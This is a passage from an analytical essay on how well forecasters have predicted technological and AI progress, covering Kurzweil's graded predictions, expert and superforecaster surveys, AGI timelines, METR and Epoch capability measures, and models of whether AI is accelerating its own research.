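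The forecasters have biases of their own. In 1994 Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took 56. People tend to be too optimistic about their own projects, and many of the boldest forecasts about AI come from people who are building it. Anyone who discounts the sceptics because of exponential growth bias should also discount the developers' timetables because of this optimism.

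### Carrying an exponential too far

The opposite error is to extend exponential growth after it has stopped. In the coronavirus study, for example, a participant who calculated that cases doubling every three days grow 32-fold in 15 days would have seemed to understand the epidemic. Confirmed cases in the United States actually rose only about elevenfold between 22 March and 6 April 2020, as people stayed at home and states imposed lockdowns.

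*COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* makes a similar criticism of German experts. One of them, the mathematician Albrecht Beutelspacher, warned of exponential growth and added, "This is a growth that people do not understand." But a straight line explained 96% of the variation in daily new cases before the lockdown, while an exponential explained only 42%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the experts were warning about what would happen without special measures, and many people had become more careful before the lockdown began. Even so, Beutelspacher said people didn't understand exponential growth when the case figures weren't growing exponentially.

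Psychologists have studied this error much less. In 2013 Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers reported experiments in which people underestimated steep growth, as usual, but overestimated growth that was already slowing. One explanation they considered was that people expect an unfamiliar trend to behave like trends they have seen before. That expectation is sensible where most growth eventually slows, but it fails for something that keeps doubling. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most or all familiar examples of exponential growth reach a limit, so S-curves may describe them better in the long run.

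Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024), in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, showed people pairs of graphs with straight, levelling-off or exponential curves and asked them to choose based on where the curves were heading. People who chose correctly tended to look at the rate of increase, while those who chose wrongly tended to rely on their existing beliefs about the subject or focus on the early part of the curve. A singularity forecaster could make either mistake as easily as a sceptic.

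Institutions make this error too, most clearly with nuclear power. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, forecast that the world would have as much as 4,450 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. Capacity had been growing by about 30% a year, and the forecast assumed that growth would slow to about 18%. The actual figure in 2000 was about 350 GW. Nobody could have told from the growth curves alone that nuclear power would grow more slowly than expected after 1974, or that solar power would grow faster than expected after 2009. Costs were a better guide, because reactors were getting more expensive as companies built more of them, while solar panels were getting cheaper.

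## Whose forecasts have done better

Forecasts have to be checked against events, because a psychological explanation of why a forecast might go wrong doesn't show whether it did. Kurzweil's forecasts are fairly easy to check because he published long lists of dated predictions. His critics mostly said what wouldn't happen soon, often without defining "soon", so much less of what they said can be checked.

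### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the predictions for 2009 himself. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure he was still quoting to Fortune (2017), where he named self-driving cars as a miss. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports another self-assessment, in which he marked 89 of 108 predictions from the same book entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in all.

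He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but was only a few years away. He thinks this is fair because the book made its predictions by decade.

Independent graders were much harsher. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer rated statements in a random order, so nobody could choose the easy ones. Armstrong told them to allow two extra years, until 2011, for a prediction to come true, and to ask whether it would have helped someone in 1999 plan for the future. Of the 531 ratings, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". The volunteers couldn't decide on the rest.

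A second group, from a website called Youtopia that rewarded volunteer work with points, gave even lower marks. Those volunteers didn't work in a random order, so their result deserves less weight.

| Who graded the 2009 predictions | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |

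Partial credit doesn't explain the gap between Kurzweil's rating of his predictions and the nine volunteers' rating. The gap is even wider if only complete successes count, at 78% by his count and 27% by theirs. Predictions that came true late don't explain much of it either, since the volunteers allowed two extra years.

Most of the difference seems to come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small iPods as pins. A reader in 1999 would more likely have imagined a computer built into the shirt. He also defends his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by pointing out that manufacturers stacked circuits in camera sensors, though he concedes that most other chips were still flat. Sometimes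 his reading is the better one. He predicted only that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist, and some American soldiers were using them by 2009, so a critic who marked this false was wrong.

The score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. The book says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, though local roads are still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which counts as one success out of two. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction would mark it false.

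The programmer Dan Luu, the strictest grader, checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% of them accurate. By the same standard, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Anyone can get a high score by predicting that little will change, so such percentages are hard to interpret without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

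Armstrong thinks even 30% accuracy would be far better than chance for predictions this specific. He calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself, which seems right. A better comparison would require knowing what other people expected in 1999. One reader suggested asking non-experts in advance whether they agree with a new set of Kurzweil's predictions, so graders could later see how often he was right when most people disagreed.

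### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, most of whom rated every statement. The results were clearly worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they marked false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected through glasses, and people to be able to touch each other convincingly at a distance. The statement with the best average rating was that the human underclass would still be an issue, and the next best was that privacy would be a major political problem despite strong encryption.

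Kurzweil's defenders say that he predicts the right events but expects them too soon, since many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If he is always ten years early, the singularity he dates to 2045 would arrive in 2055. But if things take twice as long as he expects, the 46 years from 1999 to 2045 become 92, and the singularity moves to 2091. A ten-year prediction that came true after twenty years fits both patterns. His predictions for 2019 could help to distinguish them, because a constant ten-year delay implies that most will come true by 2029, while a doubling implies that many will have to wait until 2039.

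Kurzweil's forecasts about computing itself were much better than those about its effects. He expected that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money would match the human brain, which he estimated at 20 quadrillion calculations a second. By 2019 that sum was worth about $6,000, enough for five top gaming graphics cards, which together could do roughly half a quadrillion low-precision calculations a second. The hardware was about five doublings short, out of the more than twenty he had expected over the period. That is a significant error, but a forecaster who assumed in 1999 that computing power would grow by the same amount each year would have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

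The pandemic showed how far the adoption of a technology can lag behind its availability. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019 but looked true a year later, when lockdowns kept people at home. The technology had been ready for years, but most people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

Kurzweil's forecasts about health have done badly for another reason. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is little evidence of how long anyone can live. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for gaining more than a year every year to 2029, eighteen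 years later than he first forecast.

### Nanomachines and weight-loss drugs

Kurzweil's deadlines have arrived for two of the disagreements in his 2005 book. The first was with the Nobel laureate who thought self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. By Kurzweil's reckoning, they were due by about 2025, or about 2030 if the pace of progress rises smoothly.

By late 2026 nobody had built such a machine. The closest is probably a folded-DNA device that chemists at New York University and their colleagues described in 2023. It can help assemble copies of itself, but only from DNA pieces the chemists have already prepared, and only while they control the temperature and switch on ultraviolet light at the right moments. The machines Bill Joy worried about would find their own materials and multiply without help.

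The laureate's forecast has done better so far, but the absence of nanomachines in 2026 is as consistent with a forecast of forty years as with one of a hundred. If somebody builds a nanomachine in 2045, Kurzweil's forecast will have been about 20 years too early and the laureate's about 55 years too late.

The second disagreement was over when drugs would let people eat freely without gaining weight. At the 2003 conference, James Watson forecast such drugs in fifty years, while Kurzweil expected them by 2013.

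Effective drugs arrived later than Kurzweil said but long before 2053. In December 2014 US regulators approved liraglutide for weight loss. People taking it in its main trial lost about 8% of their weight, compared with under 3% for those on a placebo. Semaglutide, approved for the same purpose in June 2021, produced an average loss of about 15% in 68 weeks. Tirzepatide followed in 2023, with losses of about 21% at the highest dose.

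If semaglutide counts as the predicted drug, it took 18 years to arrive. Kurzweil was off by eight years, and Watson by 32 if he meant that it would take the full 50 years. But the organisers had asked what the next 50 years would bring, so Watson may have meant only that such drugs would arrive before 2053.

Neither man described the drugs that were eventually developed. All three imitate gut hormones that make people feel full, so patients lose weight by eating less. Watson was clearly thinking of people with normal appetites, although patients on these drugs do, in a sense, eat as much as they want, because they want less. Kurzweil expected a drug that would block the same gene in human fat cells as in the mouse experiments, and no such drug is on sale. In 2025, more than twenty years after Kurzweil's prediction, the American company Arrowhead began human trials of a drug that silences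 a different gene in fat cells.

The successful drugs came from diabetes research, and by 2003 scientists knew that one of the hormones reduced appetite. Kurzweil was right that Watson's forecast of fifty years was too long, but he chose a method that looked promising in mice and allowed too little time for the many problems that can arise when a treatment moves from mice to people.

### What experts expected of AI

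Sceptics of AI have a mixed record too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report that compared AI research to alchemy. He had noticed that early successes led to grand promises and then to unexpected difficulties, and he correctly expected the optimism of the 1960s to fade. He also saw that computers would have great trouble with ambiguous language. But he suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits, and in 1967 a chess program beat him.

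One of Kurzweil's best forecasts was also about chess. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Kurzweil likes to mention that the champion, Garry Kasparov, had scorned computer chess only five years earlier.

These are single stories picked with hindsight. A better test is to fix the questions in advance and ask everybody the same ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, did this in 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

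The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
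| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. The superforecasters' average probability for these four events was under 10%, and all four happened. The sample is small, and the questions are closely related because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. Still, the error is large and always in the same direction.

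The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. Linear intuition can't easily explain both kinds of error, since it should have made them underestimate progress in hydrogen and carbon capture as well.

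Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. On the AI questions, though, predicting no change would have failed badly.

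The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' mistake about mathematics therefore doesn't show that they are wrong about the rest of the century.

### Dates for AGI

The institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. In the spring of 2026 it asked them when AGI would exist. To count as AGI, an AI system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as the human. More than half of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

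The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only 40% (50% of 80%). Their 75% date, on the same assumption, is 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the panel's confidence.

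The panel also forecast METR's measure of the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the published figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected in eight months.

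The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters seem to have learned from this faster than the experts. In 2022 they expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected systems to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the general public.

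Larger surveys have moved the same way. AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this an even chance of happening by about 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and by 2042 in a later one. Forecasts should change when news arrives, but good forecasters should be surprised in both directions about equally often. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that researchers had been giving too little weight to the trend, though three surveys aren't many.

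The wording of a question can change forecasts more than new developments in AI do. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question. They put the date for an even chance at 2116, almost seventy years later than their answer to the other question. Since their answers differed by that much, the researchers probably don't have a precise date in mind.

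### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters have expected too much of AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed *AI 2027*, the scenario they co-wrote, which worried Vice-President Vance. They found that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of the scenario takes about eighteen months. In July 2026 they added that their preliminary estimate from newer data was nearer 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

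In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expect slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further unless AI speeds up its own development. They are grading their own work, as Kurzweil did, but they reached a less flattering result and explained their method. Averaging their individual predictions would have given 75% in February, but they chose the lower figure because they thought it was the better measure. Their error is also small compared with the gap between their forecast and the views of most sceptics, who didn't expect anything like the scenario's events of 2027.

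Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have also moved their forecast back. In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, they expected "weakly general AI" in about 2026. By July 2026 their median was August 2028. Part of the delay may come from the question's odd conditions. For example, the same system must pass a long conversation test and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than a hundred hours of play, and no company has much reason to build a system that does both.

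Whether AI forecasts look too fast or too slow depends heavily on who made them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had been much too slow, and AI experts somewhat too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too fast. He estimates that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Todd includes his own forecasts among the slow ones, which counts in his favour, though he has argued for years that AGI could come soon.

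An anonymous website gives almost the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven predictions, of which five had reached their deadlines by September. Only the prediction of the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site says it logs the loudest predictions. Those are usually extreme, so the low score is unsurprising.

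Stories about foolish sceptics have the same problem. People remember the experts who doubted aeroplanes because aeroplanes succeeded. In 1955 a manufacturer named Alex Lewyt wrongly predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within ten years. Plenty of engineers must have doubted it, but nobody collects their names. Kurzweil chose the laureate and Watson as examples in the same way, and his book doesn't list cautious scientists who turned out to be right.

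Another failed forecast in the ledger shows why AI can do well on tests without being AGI, or even changing one profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become very good at finding certain diseases in scans, yet hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Reading scans is only part of the job, and hospitals also have to decide who is responsible for a mistake.

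### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

In 2016, the White House judged that general AI was "at least decades" away. "Decades" means at least two, so the forecast can't be confirmed before 2036, but it would be wrong if general AI arrived earlier. Halfway through that period, it has not been proved wrong.

The experts on the 2026 panel put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 if it comes this century, which works out at about 20% overall and a little less by 2036. Most of them would therefore still back the White House's forecast, although "very unlikely", the phrase in the report's covering letter, is rather strong for a chance of nearly one in five. The volunteers on Metaculus would bet against that forecast. In July 2026, their median date for a fuller kind of general AI was October 2032.

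One of Kurzweil's disagreements with sceptics should be easier to settle. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and with people and tries to tell which is which. Under the rules of the bet, three judges each question every candidate for two hours. In 2025 researchers in San Diego reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The bet remains unsettled because those conversations lasted five minutes, which gives a judge far less chance to find a weakness.

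## Whether AI progress is now speeding itself up

By the autumn of 2026, much of the argument about the singularity centred on AI research. AI systems were improving quickly and helping people build the next ones, but that help may have contributed little to the improvement. If progress depends on companies buying several times more computing power every year, it will slow when the buying slows, but if it depends mainly on AI doing the research, it could continue or even accelerate.

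### Why the same progress can look linear or exponential

The choice of scale matters for measures of AI progress, as it does for chess ratings, because, as Walsh noted, exponential growth appears linear on a logarithmic scale. The two best-known measures cover many of the same systems, but one rises linearly and the other exponentially.

The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from scores on many different tests. A single test is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch joins the tests together by assuming that a model's score follows the formula

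score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The fit depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every C and every D wouldn't change it. This makes the zero point arbitrary, as in Celsius, so a model with a C of 150 isn't twice as capable as one with a C of 75.

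METR measures a "time horizon" instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b describes how quickly the system's success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads a stricter 80% horizon off the same curve. If b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

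These are the same formula in different units. Replacing C with the logarithm of h, and D with the logarithm of t, turns Epoch's equation into METR's. Linear growth on Epoch's index should therefore appear as exponential growth on METR's measure, and it does. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the index rose from 125.8 to 150, while the time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, doubling about six times, or once for every four points on the index. At 15 points a year, the horizon should double roughly every 100 days, which is close to the 89 days METR reported in January 2026 for models since 2024.

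So neither side can settle the argument by choosing a graph. Claims about acceleration have the same problem. If someone says that AI improved twice as fast this year as last year, they are comparing two different stretches of a scale, and the speed-up could disappear on a different scale. But the scale doesn't matter if the question is how long this year's improvement would have taken without AI's help. If a company took 12 months to make an improvement that would have taken 20 without AI, it went about 1.7 times as fast on any scale.

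### What the two measures show

The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolic curves and other curves to four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

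A new method that raises the rate of progress once is what Kurzweil would expect from a new paradigm, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding itself up. The rate would have to keep rising, and it hasn't clearly done so among released models. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

METR's estimated doubling time depends heavily on where the measurement starts. The table gives the estimates METR published in January 2026 and the yearly growth each implies.

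| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to only about a month of progress at the fastest of these rates. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

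METR's measure also has a ceiling, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours. According to Metavert, METR had already increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR needs tasks that a system fails in order to locate its horizon, and when few are left, one or two results can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks are slow to add, because somebody has to spend weeks doing each one to find out how long it takes. The time horizon therefore can't currently show whether the trend has become steeper.

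### A lot of automation is not the same as acceleration

Suppose a company's research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of it instantly. The project now takes 20 days, so research goes five times as fast. If the next AI system can do only the same 80 days' worth, research will still go five times as fast, not twenty-five. The company has automated most of its work, but its progress is no longer accelerating.

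Acceleration can continue only if each new AI system adds enough to research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they die away. This threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability. A company could pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration, or make rapid progress without ever reaching it.

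This makes the statistics that laboratories like to cite hard to interpret. Anthropic says that its Claude models, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to rate who had led the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. Both figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much sooner the next model arrives.

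Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the growth in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' productivity. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.

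OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Also in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and asked for outside evaluators and a coordinated slowdown.

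All of these figures come from laboratories assessing themselves, and their employees may not be able to judge the effect accurately. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating the time saved. METR (2026) judged a survey of Anthropic's staff to be poor evidence because of this difficulty, the sample size and the framing of the questions.

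### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks studying test results, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

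The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic's progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of roughly 1.6.

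Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate.

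Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving other developers a road map. That's a fair reason for secrecy, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says can be interpreted in several ways.

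Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports the further criticism that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. This doesn't contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Running the AI systems that help with research also takes computing power, and a company could double its pace partly by running far more of them.

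Anthropic's position changed within three months. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached that point. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the July models had already reached it.

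On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, while preparing to go public, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. Sceptics can therefore no longer cite Anthropic's August finding as its current view. But the November statement to investors is partly a forecast, and the evidence that a doubling has already happened comes from METR.

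### How strong the loop has to be

Doubling the pace of progress doesn't by itself mean that progress can sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. They follow an improvement around a loop:

- Better algorithms make AI systems more capable.
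- More capable systems add to the research effort.
- The extra effort produces better algorithms.

Suppose a 10% improvement in algorithms makes AI capable enough to produce a further 6% improvement. The strength of the loop, s, is then 0.6. If growing inputs alone would improve algorithms at the rate g₀, and the loop adds s times whatever the actual rate g is, then g = g₀ + sg, so

g = g₀ / (1 − s)

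| Loop strength s | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

If the loop strength is below 1, the loop multiplies the effect of growing inputs, and progress slows if inputs stop growing. When inputs are fixed, a loop strength of 1 corresponds to r = 1 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r.

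Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Figures like those they cite give about the same threshold. Suppose that in a year research effort triples, algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, computing grows 3.3-fold and the index rises 15 points. In natural logarithms, the first three growth rates are 1.10, 1.25 and 1.19. Algorithms and computing together grow by 2.44 log units, so each unit raises the index by 15/2.44, or 6.1 points. Each log unit of research effort produces 1.25/1.10, or 1.14 units of better algorithms. The loop is self-sustaining if 6.1 × 1.14 × x is at least 1, where x is the gain in research effort per index point, in log units. x must therefore be at least 0.14, a rise of about 15%.

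They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on how much faster engineers say they work. That would give the loop a strength of about 0.6, slightly short of self-sustaining. They add that the gain has recently been increasing. A note from METR (2026), where two of them work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Naam's estimate

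Ramez Naam argued years ago that designing better minds gets harder too quickly for runaway progress, and he has now made the same case with data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Naam (2026) thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts s at 0.1 to 0.2. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion.

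Naam's diagram of the loop links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, so their threshold can be used to reconstruct what his estimate implies. If a self-sustaining loop needs x to be 0.14, a loop 5 to 10 times weaker has an x of 0.014 to 0.028, so each point on the index makes research 1.4% to 2.8% more productive. The best public score rose by about 25 points between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Compounded over that rise, Naam's implied figures make research 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while 9% a point makes it more than eight times as productive.

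The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI has already helped researchers. Naam relies on OpenAI's data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes those data as showing that AI automates only short pieces of the research process. They are better evidence about research than engineers' impressions of their own speed, but they may miss help that doesn't complete a task, such as finding a mistake in an experiment before it runs.

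Cotra's reading of METR's report suggests a figure between the two. She points out that capability also depends on training compute, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for problems that have since become harder, she estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain they report in informal polls.

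But a tenfold gain in labour raises total research effort only about 3.2-fold if the computing for experiments hasn't grown with it. Spread over 25 points, that is about 5% a point, which makes the loop roughly a third as strong as it needs to be. Anthropic's unreleased models score above the public ones, so the gain per point would be somewhat lower still. By Cotra's argument, the labour required also grows quickly. If algorithms and computing contribute equally, raising overall progress from twice the old pace to four times would mean improving algorithms seven times as fast instead of three, which would take 49 times the labour instead of nine.

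METR's result is harder to fit with Naam's figure. A loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 speeds up algorithms by at most a quarter, but METR's best guess is that AI has made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Naam's argument that there was no sign of acceleration is now weaker, since he wrote his essay in September, before METR published. He could still be right about the loop, because the formula describes a steady pace. When AI first becomes useful, it raises research effort in one jump, and progress can be fast for a while before harder problems slow it down.

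Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a burst could end. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 hours of computing, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but making it infinitely efficient only cuts the total to 50. The first improvements reduce the total sharply, and later ones hardly matter until AI can also improve the other process.

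Naam's estimate also describes the loop as it was in 2026, and nobody knows how fast it is strengthening. If its strength doubled every year, a loop at 0.6 would become self-sustaining in about nine months, and one at 0.1 in a little over three years. So even someone who accepts his figure shouldn't be confident that no runaway can start before 2030.

### When the inputs stop multiplying

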